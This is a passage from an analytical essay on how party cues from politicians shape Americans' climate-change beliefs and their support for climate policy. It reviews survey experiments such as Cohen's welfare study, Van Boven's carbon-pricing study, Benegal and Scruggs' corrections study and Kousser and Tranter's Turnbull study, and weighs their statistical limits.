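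The studies also draw their cues from different sources. The 2012 study counts statements in Congress, while the later one counts cues in news coverage. Most of Senator Whitehouse's weekly speeches to an empty chamber would count only under the first measure, and a president's speech would count only under the second. This difference matters because the studies cover different periods. A Republican held the presidency for seven of the nine years in the 2012 study, so congressional Democrats were often their party's main voices. The later study includes four more years under President Barack Obama, when Republicans who disliked him had a more prominent Democrat to react against. A better comparison would relate both kinds of cue to both kinds of opinion, for each party, over the same quarters.

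### Conservative media and organized denial

Merkley and Stecula had newspaper data but no measure of conservative media, which is a large gap because many Republicans get their news there. If conservative hosts attack climate policy whenever Democrats promote it, Republicans may be following the hosts. Democratic messages could then have no direct effect on Republicans, and the study would still find that skepticism rose after those messages increased. There is some evidence for this explanation, since Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster found that Republicans were less concerned about climate change when Rush Limbaugh gave it more airtime.

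Participants in the experiment reacted to a Democratic cue with no radio host present, which is evidence against the most extreme version of this objection. But the experiment can't show how much of the increase in skepticism outside the survey came from such reactions.

Many sociologists attribute Republican skepticism mainly to organized denial. Since the late 1980s, fossil fuel companies, foundations and conservative think tanks have paid for reports, books and experts that dispute climate science. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticizes the environmental movement, argues instead that conservatives mostly encountered climate change through warnings from politicians they opposed, and that coverage even in mainstream conservative outlets was more mixed than the usual account suggests.

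Few voters read think-tank reports, as the essay says, but the reports could have influenced voters indirectly by giving arguments to Republican politicians and broadcasters, who then used them in public. In that case, the think-tank campaign would be partly responsible for the hostile Republican cues, which had the larger coefficient in Merkley and Stecula's data. The campaign and the backlash against Democratic leaders could also have reinforced each other, with the campaign supplying arguments to Republicans who wanted a reason to disagree with Al Gore.

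*From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, a review of research on climate polarization, gives a broader version of the sociological explanation. "Anti-reflexivity" refers to efforts to defend the industrial economy against evidence of the damage it does. In one study in the review, Republicans went from trusting science the most of any group in the early 1970s to trusting it the least by the 2000s. In another, conservatives distrusted "impact science", which studies harm to health and the environment, but trusted "production science", which helps industry make things, more than liberals did.

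A loss of trust this large is unlikely to be mainly a reaction to Democrats talking about climate change. The loss of trust could have made Republicans receptive to attacks on climate research, whoever made them.

In a 2013 study, Guber compared the environment with nearly a dozen other issues in Gallup's surveys, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration, and found an unusually large party gap on the environment. The parties have moved apart on most subjects, but general polarization doesn't explain why this gap was so large, so something more specific to the issue must have contributed.

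### Evolution, other countries and the 1990s

To separate leaders' influence from general distrust of science, Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, which politicians rarely discuss. Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on both. If they did so only because they distrust scientists, following the news should affect their views on both subjects about equally. If leaders are responsible for climate skepticism, conservatives who follow the news should be more skeptical about climate change in particular, because that is the subject on which they hear partisan messages.

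In the second pattern, which Tesler found, conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change but had no relation to their views on evolution. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Religious belief affects views on evolution so strongly that there may be little left for the news to change, and people who follow the news also encounter organized skeptics and arguments about the cost of climate policy.

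He also found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were *more* likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. The anti-reflexivity account does not easily explain this, because attentive conservatives should have been among the first to notice a threat to industry. The finding fits the idea that they learned to be skeptical from politics.

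The third comparison was between countries. The United States was the only country where Tesler found both that conservatives with more interest in politics were more skeptical of climate change and that liberals with more interest were more convinced of it. If conservative values alone led people to climate skepticism, politically interested conservatives in other countries should have shown a similar pattern. But countries differ in many other ways, including the strength of their fossil fuel industries and their conservative media.

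Tesler's comparisons are evidence that political messages caused much of the division, but weaker evidence about which party's messages were responsible. Attentive conservatives hear Democrats call for action and Republicans mock it, often in the same news report. The comparison with evolution can't separate the effects of the two parties' messages because neither party says much about evolution.

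His survey experiment bears more directly on this question. The results suggest that Americans would be less skeptical about human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would make no such difference. The warming result seems to contradict Merkley and Stecula's experiment, in which supportive cues from Republicans did not reduce skepticism.

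The two experiments may have measured different things. News that many Republicans in Congress accept climate science suggests that the party has changed its position, while a supportive quotation from one Republican politician suggests only that he or she disagrees with the party. A party member looking for the party's position should respond to the first and can ignore the second. Tesler's conclusion, drawn from a national survey, is also about Americans in general, whereas the disappointing result in the other experiment is about strong Republicans. Independents and weaker partisans may be easier to persuade.

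The 2008 presidential election is one example of supportive cues from the top of the Republican Party. John McCain's position on climate change was nearly identical to Barack Obama's, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016), which summarizes work on Gallup polls by Riley Dunlap, Aaron McCright and Jerrod Yarosh. The parties' voters moved further apart afterward, as hopes that Obama would pass climate legislation faded amid gridlock.

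McCain's position evidently did not win Republicans over as a group. That could be because a single leader has limited influence, because other Republicans were voting against climate bills at the time, or because Obama's victory led people to associate the issue with Democrats. The recession also began in the same period, so the example can't distinguish among these explanations.

### Donald Trump as a test

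Donald Trump sends a clearer cue than McCain did. He has called climate change a hoax and opposes policies to limit it, and as president he gets more attention than any member of Congress. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes*, published online in the *International Political Science Review* in December 2025, examines whether he has affected Republicans' skepticism. *Backlash or reinforcement?* examines whether his first inauguration affected the differences in climate belief among Democrats, Republicans and independents, or support for fracking and nuclear energy.

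The two processes could happen at once, but they would have different effects. If people follow leaders they like, Trump's election should have made Republicans more skeptical of climate change, and if they react against leaders they dislike, it should have made Democrats more convinced of it.

The surveys from Trump's first term fit these predictions only loosely. *Emotional foundations of the public climate change divide* used data from people interviewed both before and after the 2016 election and found a general decrease in belief in climate change immediately afterward. Feelings toward the Republican Party became more positive and less negative. A simple backlash account would have predicted the opposite for Democrats. But the second interviews took place so soon after the election that they may have captured a brief reaction to Trump's victory, before people had seen any of his climate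 policy.

Mother Jones' *Donald Trump Might Be Making Climate Denial More Popular* (2018) reports that by early 2018, belief in climate change and concern about it had fallen slightly in most of Gallup's categories after two years of increases. A separate survey by Yale and George Mason universities found that the "Trump effect" on Republican voters was already fading. According to a summary by republicEn, a group of conservatives who favor climate action, Republican voters had become more convinced since the fall of 2017 that humans are causing warming, more worried about it and more supportive of climate policies. Support for limiting carbon dioxide from power plants had risen by 9 percent, and support for a carbon tax that returns its revenue had risen by 7 percent.

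Trump had not softened his views during those months. If his cues had a strong and lasting effect, Republican opinion probably would not have recovered while he continued to send them. One possible explanation is that most Republicans already knew their party's position, so hearing it again from Trump added little. The changes are also small, and sampling error could explain part of them. Either way, a president's influence over a few months is a poor guide to the effects of decades of party conflict.

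The share of Democrats who blame human pollution for warming has risen since 2001. Backlash against Trump could explain part of the rise, but Democratic leaders urged the same belief throughout the period, and Democrats may simply have been following them.

### Should Democrats talk less about climate change?

Democrats have been divided ahead of the 2026 midterm elections over whether to talk about climate change. Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* (2026) describes the dispute. In January, Senator Whitehouse told people who care about fossil fuel pollution to ignore "climate hushers", his term for those who want Democrats to stop talking about climate. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank founded in 2025, took the other side in a report that advised, "Don't Say Climate Change."

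Searchlight found that voters in competitive areas overwhelmingly agree that climate change is a problem but do not prioritize it. It also found that people strongly associate the terms "climate" and "climate change" with Democrats, and recommended dropping both. Tré Easton, its vice president of public policy, describes this as a way to elect Democrats who care about the climate. He does not claim that dropping the terms will make Republicans less skeptical.

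Other polls also show that climate action has broad support but low priority. In a survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, most voters preferred a candidate who supports climate action, yet climate change ranked 17th of 25 issues among registered voters. Whitehouse cites a figure that 65% of voters think climate change is raising their costs, which is consistent with the Yale findings. The University of Chicago's *Americans’ Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change* reports that 69% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans consider climate policy very important.

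These numbers measure what voters care about now, not what would happen if Democratic leaders spoke less about climate change. Whitehouse argues that voters lose enthusiasm for an issue when leaders stop talking about it, and the 2012 study found something similar for national concern. Merkley and Stecula's results suggest that speaking less could help among Republicans. A party might reasonably choose either course, depending on whether it more urgently needs to motivate its own voters or to avoid provoking the other party's.

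The backlash evidence is a weak argument for Democratic leaders to stay silent, though. Merkley and Stecula studied a period in which many Republicans were still learning where the parties stood. In 2026 they know, and they wouldn't forget if Democratic leaders said less. Republican leaders would also keep talking. Trump attacked "the green new scam" at Davos in the same month as Whitehouse's posts. Hostile Republican cues were associated with skepticism at least as strongly as Democratic cues were.

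Most of the Democrats in this dispute still promote clean energy but are changing how they talk about it. Representative Jared Huffman of California calls the new emphasis on affordability a sharper message and denies that it is a retreat. Tom Steyer, who made climate change central to his 2020 presidential campaign, left it out of the ad that launched his campaign for governor of California, but he says he talks about it constantly in terms of clean air, insurance and electricity costs. The Democratic pollster Andrew Baumann cites Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, who won their races for governor in 2025, as examples of what a message about energy costs can do. Two victories can't show whether the message helped, because many other things affect an election.

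Avoiding the phrase "climate change" may help if the phrase puts Republicans off. It should help less if they are reacting to the speaker, since a Republican who hears about cheap solar power from a Democratic governor still knows that the governor is a Democrat. Candidates in different states already use different language, so researchers could compare how Republican opinion changes from state to state. They would have to account for Democrats being most likely to avoid the word "climate" where voters are already skeptical.

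## What a party's endorsement does to support for a climate policy

A Democratic candidate who talks about cheap power instead of climate change alters the message but not the speaker. In several experiments, researchers instead gave everyone the same description of a policy, varied only which party was said to support it, and measured how much participants supported it themselves.

### Welfare policies with the labels switched

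These experiments are modeled on a study of welfare policy, Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative college students with strong feelings about welfare and gave them what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Some read about a generous program that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. Others read about a stringent one that paid $250 a month and ended after a year and a half. No existing state program was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second. In the report, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse. Students then rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

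| Supporters, according to the report | Policy | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Stringent | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Stringent | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh program from Democrats to a lavish one from Republicans by about two points, and conservatives preferred the lavish Republican program by about three.

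The students could tell the policies apart. In a second study, liberals who read no party information rated the generous program 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as those who knew little. In a third study, students who saw party labels reported reading as carefully as those who did not, and remembered about as many details.

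The fourth study suggests how the labels worked. Liberal students read about a job training program and wrote editorials that they believed would go to policymakers. 76% wrote in favor when the report did not mention parties, but 71% wrote against the program when the report mentioned that Democrats opposed it. Students in the second group also tended to imagine a different program, thinking more about menial work and less about good wages. The party's position had changed what they thought the policy was, as well as whether they liked it. Few of them noticed this influence. Across the studies, students rated the proposal's details and their own philosophy of government as the main influences on their opinion, with the parties' views well below both.

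Cohen also found, though he had not predicted it, that each party was more persuasive when it supported a policy that went against its usual leanings. With Republican support, the generous policy averaged 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. With Democratic support, the stringent policy averaged 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, though that difference could easily be chance. People may trust a source more when it argues against its usual position. But as in Tesler's experiment, the cue described many members of the party, not a lone dissenter.

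The samples were small, and Cohen chose people with strong views, who may follow their party more than most. The first report also quoted politicians, so some students may have responded to the arguments. Cohen checked this by giving 29 liberals the generous policy without quotations. Their average fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it, so the label had an effect without the arguments.

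### The same carbon policy from either party

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) applied the method to climate change with a larger and more varied sample. In 2014 the researchers surveyed a national panel of 1,056 people (458 Democrats, 433 Republicans and 165 independents). Each person read about a policy that had supposedly been before Congress. Some read about cap-and-trade, which people associated with Democrats. Others read about a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which charges for emissions and uses the money to cut other taxes, an idea with some prominent conservative supporters. The researchers also randomly varied whether people read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and House Republicans had opposed it, or the reverse.

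Respondents rated their support from −3 to +3, with 0 as neutral. They also estimated how the average Democrat and the average Republican would answer. The table shows ratings averaged across the two policies.

| Group | Party proposing the policy | Actual support | Support that respondents estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democrats | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.85 | −0.05 |
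| Republicans | Democrats | −0.07 | −0.82 |
| Republicans | Republicans | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The gap between the parties depended heavily on the sponsor:

Democratic proposal: 1.45 − (−0.07) = 1.52

Republican proposal: 0.85 − 0.67 = 0.18

Switching the sponsor from Democratic to Republican removed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the parties, but only about half of that came from higher Republican support. Republicans' support rose by 0.74, while Democrats' fell by 0.60. With the parties weighted equally, average support rose only from 0.69 to 0.76, because the drop among Democrats offset most of the rise among Republicans.

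Willingness to e-mail a representative in favor of the policy followed the same pattern. Among Democrats, 43% said they would do so when Democrats had proposed the policy and 30% when Republicans had. Among Republicans, the figures were 22% and 30%. At those rates, in a district with 100 people from each party, 65 would offer to write for a Democratic proposal and 60 for a Republican one. Half of the second group would be Republicans, compared with a third of the first, which matters to a Republican legislator who worries about his own voters. Fewer people would probably send the e-mail than said they would, because agreeing in a survey is easier.

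The content of the policy had a smaller effect. Support averaged 0.89 for the carbon tax and 0.56 for cap-and-trade, a difference of 0.33. Republicans did not favor the tax over cap-and-trade any more than Democrats did, even though the tax was designed to suit conservative principles. The sponsor mattered about equally for both policies.

Van Boven and his co-authors argue that doubt about climate science only partly explains why Republicans oppose climate policy. On average across four statements about climate change, 70% of the Republicans in the 2014 sample agreed, and a policy's sponsor still affected support after the researchers accounted for belief. Belief may still matter a good deal, since Republicans were much less convinced than Democrats. The experiment shows only that a party label can change support among people with similar beliefs about the climate.

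The proposals were fictional, so real voters might have behaved differently. Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, ran a similar test with a climate initiative on Washington State's 2016 ballot. They randomly assigned 504 prospective voters to read genuine endorsements, either from Democrats with Republicans opposed or from Republicans with Democrats opposed. Democrats supported the initiative more than Republicans did in both cases, but the gap was wider when the endorsements came from Democrats. A second, preregistered study of 1,178 people found the same pattern. Preregistration means recording the research plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

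The endorsements were real, but each voter saw the parties more neatly divided than they were in the campaign. Each side must have had politicians from both parties, because the researchers found real endorsements of each kind. A voter who saw all of them would have received a weaker cue.

### Guessing what fellow partisans think

Respondents in the 2014 study greatly overestimated how much other people follow their party. They expected Republican support to swing by 1.75 points, from −0.82 to 0.93, depending on which party sponsored the policy, but it swung by 0.74. They expected Democratic support to swing by 1.60 points, but it swung by 0.60. They also expected Republicans to firmly oppose Democratic proposals, but Republicans were neutral about them on average.

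A *perceived norm* is what a person believes other members of their group think. Van Boven and his co-authors propose that party labels work partly through these norms. A Republican who reads that Democrats have proposed a carbon tax assumes that other Republicans oppose it and doesn't want to stand apart from them. Bob Inglis said that when he spoke to House Republicans in Utah, nobody asked about climate change in front of the group, but people told him privately that something had to be done. He thought they were afraid that a "loudmouth" would attack anyone who spoke up. If everyone keeps quiet for this reason, they will all overestimate how many of the others oppose action.

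The researchers tested the idea with a *mediation analysis*. Like Carmichael and Brulle's model of leaders, news coverage and concern, it traces an indirect path by multiplying two numbers. For Republicans, the first is how much the sponsor's party changed their estimate of other Republicans' support. The second is how much their own support differed for each extra point in that estimate, among people who had read about the same sponsor. The product, called the indirect effect, was 1.11. If Republicans' estimates changed by the same 1.75 points as the whole sample's, the second number would be about 0.63:

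1.75 × 0.63 ≈ 1.1

The indirect effect through estimates of what Democrats thought was only −0.21. Among Democrats, a Republican sponsor had an indirect effect of −0.89 through estimates of what other Democrats thought and 0.17 through estimates of what Republicans thought. People's support was therefore tied much more closely to what they thought their own side believed than to what they thought the other side believed.

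Random assignment makes the first number in the multiplication a causal effect, but the second is only a correlation. Republicans who liked the policy may have assumed that other Republicans would like it too, so that their own opinion shaped the perceived norm. Or Republicans who trust party leaders may both favor the leaders' proposals and expect other Republicans to do the same. Mediation analysis can't distinguish these possibilities from the researchers' account, though it could have counted against that account if Republicans' estimates of other Republicans' support had been unrelated to their own support.

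The size of the two indirect effects is also a reason for doubt. They add up to 0.90 for Republicans, whose support changed by 0.74 in total, and to −0.72 for Democrats, whose support changed by −0.60. If these figures are in the units of the support scale, perceived norms would account for more than the entire effect of the sponsor. That would be easy to explain if some people were attributing their own views to their party.

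The Washington study also used mediation analysis, so it has the same weakness. A better test is to change the perceived norm directly, which Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) did in *Social norms explain prioritization of climate policy*. They studied the priority people give climate change rather than their support for a policy. They began with a 2016 survey of 887 Democrats and Republicans, who rated the importance of 19 issues and estimated how others would rate them. People gave climate change a higher priority if they thought their own party did, even after the researchers accounted for ideology, environmental values and belief in climate change. Their estimates of the other party's priorities made almost no difference.

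In 2019 the researchers ran an experiment with 137 Democrats and 80 Republicans from Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a chart from an imaginary national survey, in which either about 80% or about 20% of each party treated climate change as a priority. They then rated its priority from −3 (should not be done) to +3 (top priority). The average rating was 1.59 among participants who saw the higher figure for their own party and 0.96 among those who saw the lower one. The researchers assigned the charts at random, so the difference is causal evidence that a perceived norm can change people's answers.

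The other party's position had no significant effect, so there was no sign of the backlash that Merkley and Stecula found among strong Republicans. The two experiments are not closely comparable, because the chart described ordinary voters, while Merkley and Stecula's cues came from politicians. Cole's sample was also small enough to miss a modest effect. In-party norms had a statistically significant influence among Republicans but not among Democrats. That contrast is unreliable, because the difference between the parties was not itself significant and only about 20 Republicans read each version of the chart.

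Telling Republicans how many other Republicans care about the climate can help campaigners only if the true figure is higher than people imagine. Correcting the estimates in the 2014 study would mean telling Republicans that their fellow partisans are neutral about Democratic proposals, which removes a reason to oppose those proposals but gives little reason to support them. Accurate information about priorities would help even less. Republicans in the 2016 survey placed climate change well below their average issue, so an accurate chart would look more like the discouraging version than the encouraging one.

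### Is it foolish to follow a party?

Van Boven and his co-authors treat the influence of party labels as a problem to overcome, while other scholars defend following them as a sensible shortcut. Van Boven's team concedes that the shortcut may be reasonable for an individual but argues that it adds needless conflict. Suspicion of the other party's proposals has some logic on issues where one party's gain is the other's loss, but climate change harms both. They also report that 86% of respondents thought a good citizen should give more weight to a policy's content than to the parties' positions, while 5% thought the reverse.

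That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can believe that policies should be judged by their content and still use the sponsor as a clue to that content. The students in Cohen's study did something like this when they inferred from the Democrats' opposition that a training program would offer poor jobs. Using the sponsor as a clue may be reasonable for a carbon tax, because its effects depend on details that few voters can check, such as whether Congress would return the money.

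The shortcut account predicts that information weakens party cues, but the evidence for this once looked contradictory. Cohen's students followed their party even when they had plenty of detail, and in the Washington study, people who knew more about the policy were more divided by party. But the political scientist John Bullock reported in 2011 that a policy's content could matter more than party cues when people received an extensive description of it. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, which cites his result, adds that cues have little effect on opinions about abortion, where most people know what they think.

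The same article's experiments, as summarized by LSE (2019), found that party cues mattered less when a policy was clearly liberal or conservative. Given a choice between a sales tax and an income tax, Democrats would back either one if their party did. They stopped following the party once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from the poor. The information may have had this effect because it concerned a consequence Democrats already cared about.

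The most direct test is *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026), which used two large experiments to separate the effect of having information from the effect of thinking hard. Earlier studies had confused the two. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder without the information did not. This helps explain the Washington result. Well-informed voters differ from other voters in many ways, including how closely they follow politics, so a correlation between knowledge and division does not show what would happen if everyone received the same facts.

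The finding supports the shortcut account of party cues but does not prove it. According to *Policy over party* (2026), a summary from the NOMIS Foundation, which lists McKay among its researchers, some people may use the details to judge a policy on its merits, while others may search them for new signs of what their group would think. A Republican who reads that a carbon tax replaces part of the income tax could use that detail in either way. The experiments were not specifically about climate policy, and the effect of information varied by issue.

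Warning people about partisan bias may also help. In an experiment described by the University at Buffalo, a short reminder that party cues can distort judgment reduced the effect of a Republican endorsement on Republicans by 13.8 percentage points. The comparable reduction among Democrats was 6 points and less certain. The reminder did not work for every kind of cue.

### How far the results travel

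Party cues are much stronger on some issues than on others. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, combined existing data with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that differences between issues alone make the effect of party cues vary one-third to two-thirds as much as it does across published studies. Cohen and Bullock may therefore disagree partly because they asked about different policies. The 2014 climate study found similar effects for two policies, but both put a price on carbon, so its results may not hold for solar subsidies or power plant rules.

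A more serious limitation of the 2014 experiment is that whenever one party proposed the policy, the other opposed it. A Republican who read about a Republican proposal also read that Democrats opposed it, so the experiment can't show whether he was following his own party or reacting against the Democrats. It also had no version without party labels. If Republicans would have given an unlabeled policy a score of 0.6 (an invented figure), almost the whole difference between −0.07 and 0.67 would come from Democratic sponsors driving them away. If they would have given it 0, almost all of the difference would come from Republican sponsors attracting them. A campaign would need to know which, because the first case calls for keeping Democrats out of view and the second for recruiting Republicans.

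The researchers defend the pairing as realistic, since one party rarely gives strong support to a politicized policy without the other opposing it. That describes Congress fairly, but it leaves out support from both parties, which many climate campaigners want. Cole and her co-authors included that case in their 2019 experiment. People gave climate change the highest priority when the chart showed both parties treating it as a priority, averaging 1.74 compared with 1.12 across the other versions.

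*Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024), a working paper, tested how voters interpret the other party's support for a policy their own party has proposed. They might take it as a sign that their party has given up too much, or that the policy is good enough to persuade opponents. Survey experiments with representative samples supported the second interpretation. If that holds for climate policy, a bill with sponsors from both parties could avoid the loss of Democratic support that came with a purely Republican proposal.

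All of these experiments measured opinions soon after people read the cue. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* cites research in which newspaper opinion pieces kept about half their effect for up to a month, but notes that party cues could fade faster if people absorb them with little thought.

Parties may also have less influence over their voters outside experiments. *Do voters follow?* surveyed Norwegians four times before, during and after the government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Party cues affected opinion only modestly as the proposal became prominent, and when a party changed its position, its voters did not automatically change theirs. Norway has more parties than the United States, and begging is a simpler subject than carbon pricing, so American voters might follow their parties more readily on climate policy. But they would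 also hear from opponents, journalists and interest groups for months, whereas the people in the 2014 experiment read one description and answered at once.

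## Republican politicians who break with their party

In Cohen's welfare experiments, each party was more persuasive when it backed a policy against its usual leanings. Campaigners who recruit Republican politicians to speak about climate change hope individual speakers can have the same effect.

### Why a surprising speaker may be believed

A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more likely:

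likelihood ratio = P(statement if the claim is true) / P(statement if the claim is false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that climate change is a serious threat. Her odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. When she hears a senator say that the threat is serious, she should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio.

| Senator (invented numbers) | Says so if the threat is serious | Says so if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterward |
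|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 44% |
| Republican | 20% | 4% | 5 | 77% |

The Democrat would probably have said it anyway, so she learns little from him. The Republican is unlikely to say it in either case, but he is five times as likely to say it if it is true than if it is false. His statement would be just as surprising if he enjoyed provoking his colleagues and would make it 4% of the time whether or not it was true, but she would then learn nothing from it. The political scientist Randall Calvert made this argument formally in 1985, showing why advice from a biased source can be valuable when it goes against the bias. A risk to the speaker's career strengthens the evidence, because few politicians would take that risk for a claim they doubted.

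The same numbers also make other Republicans' silence informative. A Republican senator says nothing 80% of the time if the threat is serious and 96% of the time if it isn't, so each silence is weak evidence against the threat. If one Republican speaks and nine do not, and the listener treats all ten as independent witnesses, the combined ratio is:

5 × (0.80/0.96)⁹ ≈ 0.97

Her belief ends up at 39%, almost exactly where it started. A lone dissenter could therefore persuade someone who hears only him but have no effect on someone who knows where the rest of the party stands.

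The listener may also decide that the senator is no longer really a Republican. She would then expect him to talk like a Democrat, and the ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.2. Suspecting that he wants praise from journalists or votes from moderates would also lower the ratio. An unexpected messenger has to surprise people and still look like a Republican, which gets harder the further he moves from the party's position.

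### Corrections from Republicans, Democrats and scientists

*Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) tested whether the source of a correction matters. Its 1,338 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, were 20% Republican, 40% Democratic and 31% independent. Everyone read an article in which Senator Inhofe called the science unsettled and climate regulations "alarmist". All but one group also read a paragraph in which Inhofe's critics cited findings that humans have caused most of the warming since 1950. The critics were scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians, depending on the group, and the paragraph was otherwise nearly identical. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much they agreed that scientists have reached a consensus on warming and that humans are the main cause, and how important a problem climate change is.

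The two researchers reported in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, that Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the science when Republicans made the correction. Republican corrections had the largest advantage over scientists' corrections, up to 15%, on the importance of climate change. Corrections from Democrats made only a slight difference. Democrats also agreed more after a Republican correction than after a Democratic one, which the likelihood ratio can explain but party loyalty can't.

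In an April 2015 pilot study, about 970 people rated their belief that climate change is happening, again from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings by party.

| Readers in the pilot | No correction | Scientists | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 6.39 | 7.20 | 6.51 | 7.61 |
| Independents | 7.62 | 8.59 | 7.56 | 8.17 |
| Democrats | 8.71 | 8.88 | 8.64 | 8.90 |

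Among Republican readers, Republican critics beat Democratic ones by 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.45, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They beat scientists by only 0.4 points, with a similar standard error, which is no evidence of a real difference. Among independents, scientists did best. The critics' wording also varied with their party in the pilot, so it may explain some of the differences.

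A correction from Republican politicians raised Republicans' average score on whether humans are the main cause of climate change from 5.45 to 6.23. The paper marks this increase as statistically significant, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. Democrats became slightly less convinced that humans are the main cause after reading a correction from politicians of either party.

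The main study fixed the wording problem but had only about 60 to 70 Republicans in each group. If Republicans who read the scientists' correction rated the importance of climate change at 5 (an assumption), a 15% increase would be 0.75 points. The standard error would be a little over 0.4 if answers were as spread out as in the pilot. The 15% figure was also the largest of several differences. The claim that Republicans persuade other Republicans better than Democrats do is therefore better supported than the better-known claim that they persuade them better than scientists do.

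Comparisons across the whole sample are also less reliable than comparisons within a party. By chance, 47% of the people who read the Republican correction were Democrats, compared with 36% to 39% in the other groups. That would have raised that group's average even if the correction had had no effect.

A bigger limitation is that all participants read Inhofe's denial first. A Republican correction may only have offset the effect of his denial by showing that the party was divided. Without a group that read nothing, the experiment can't show whether anyone ended up more convinced than they were at the start.

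### An Australian conservative leader

Malcolm Turnbull, a leader in Australia's conservative Liberal-National Coalition, supported an emissions trading scheme, a form of cap-and-trade, which was unusual for his side. In *The influence of political leaders on climate change attitudes*, Kousser and Tranter (2018) ran an experiment in a national mail survey that 1,211 people completed in 2015 and 2016. They randomly varied whether the question mentioned that Turnbull and Labor leader Bill Shorten both favored the scheme.

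| Voters | Support with no leaders named | Support with both leaders named |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 49% | 58% |
| No party | 74% | 72% |
| Labor | 90% | 80% |
| Greens | 97% | 88% |

An endorsement from the right can narrow the partisan gap on a policy without raising overall support. Naming the leaders reduced the gap in support between Labor and Coalition voters from 41 points to 22, but about half of that came from lower support among Labor voters. Kousser and Tranter suggest that Turnbull's approval made the scheme look less ambitious to the left. Overall support did not change significantly. Van Boven and his co-authors found much the same pattern when Republicans sponsored a climate policy in the United States.

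The increase among Coalition voters is also uncertain. Assuming about 400 respondents identified with the Coalition, a 9-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points. The evidence that the parties moved closer together is stronger (p = 0.016), though it weakened to p = 0.07 when the researchers accounted for belief in human-caused climate change.

The question is also not a clean test of a dissenter's influence, because it named Shorten as well, and Turnbull became prime minister about a month after the survey began, so many Coalition voters may have seen him as their own leader. A second question told some respondents that the previous prime minister, Tony Abbott, wanted to reduce Australia's renewable energy target and that Shorten wanted to keep it. Among Coalition voters, support for keeping the target fell from 70% to 54%. Conservative voters seem willing to follow their leaders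 whether those leaders support or oppose climate policy, although Labor's support for the target may also have turned some of them against it.

### Tests with weak results

In Merkley and Stecula's 2019 experiment, Republicans who supported the climate consensus did not make other Republicans less skeptical. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey experiment on climate change, COVID-19 and vaccines that compared standard corrections with ones citing a scientific consensus. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of teaching materials, support from a person's own party did not make the consensus corrections more effective, while association with the other party made them less credible. The experiment only partly tests unexpected messengers, because Democrats aren't surprised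 to hear other Democrats defend climate science. Baldwin and Lammers in 2016 and Kim and colleagues in 2021 also did not confirm that climate messages work better on conservatives when the speaker is conservative.

The number of dissenters might explain some of the disagreement. Benegal and Scruggs told readers that "several Republicans" had criticized Inhofe, and named three. In their pilot, they said that a growing number of Republican senators accepted climate change and its risks. Turnbull was a senior figure in his party. Like the news about Congress in Tesler's experiment, these cues suggest that the party itself may be moving. But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and a proper test would vary only the number of Republicans who speak.

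If the number of Republican speakers matters more than how surprising each one is, a campaign would do better with ten than with one, but ten could be hard to find. Stecuła, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation*, conclude that Republican voters seem to have followed when Republican leaders changed course, but that such cases have been rare or politically damaging.

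### What Bob Inglis and others paid

Bob Inglis is the usual example of how breaking with the party on climate change can hurt a Republican politician. After years of dismissing climate change because Al Gore cared about it, he changed his mind and proposed a carbon tax. He then lost the 2010 Republican primary for his seat in South Carolina. His position on climate change may not have been the only reason, since he had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which angered many Republican voters.

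His defeat is good evidence that he meant what he said. It may also have made him less useful to the cause, because he was no longer a Republican congressman and skeptical voters could describe him as someone the party had thrown out. He kept trying to persuade conservatives, including in video ads.

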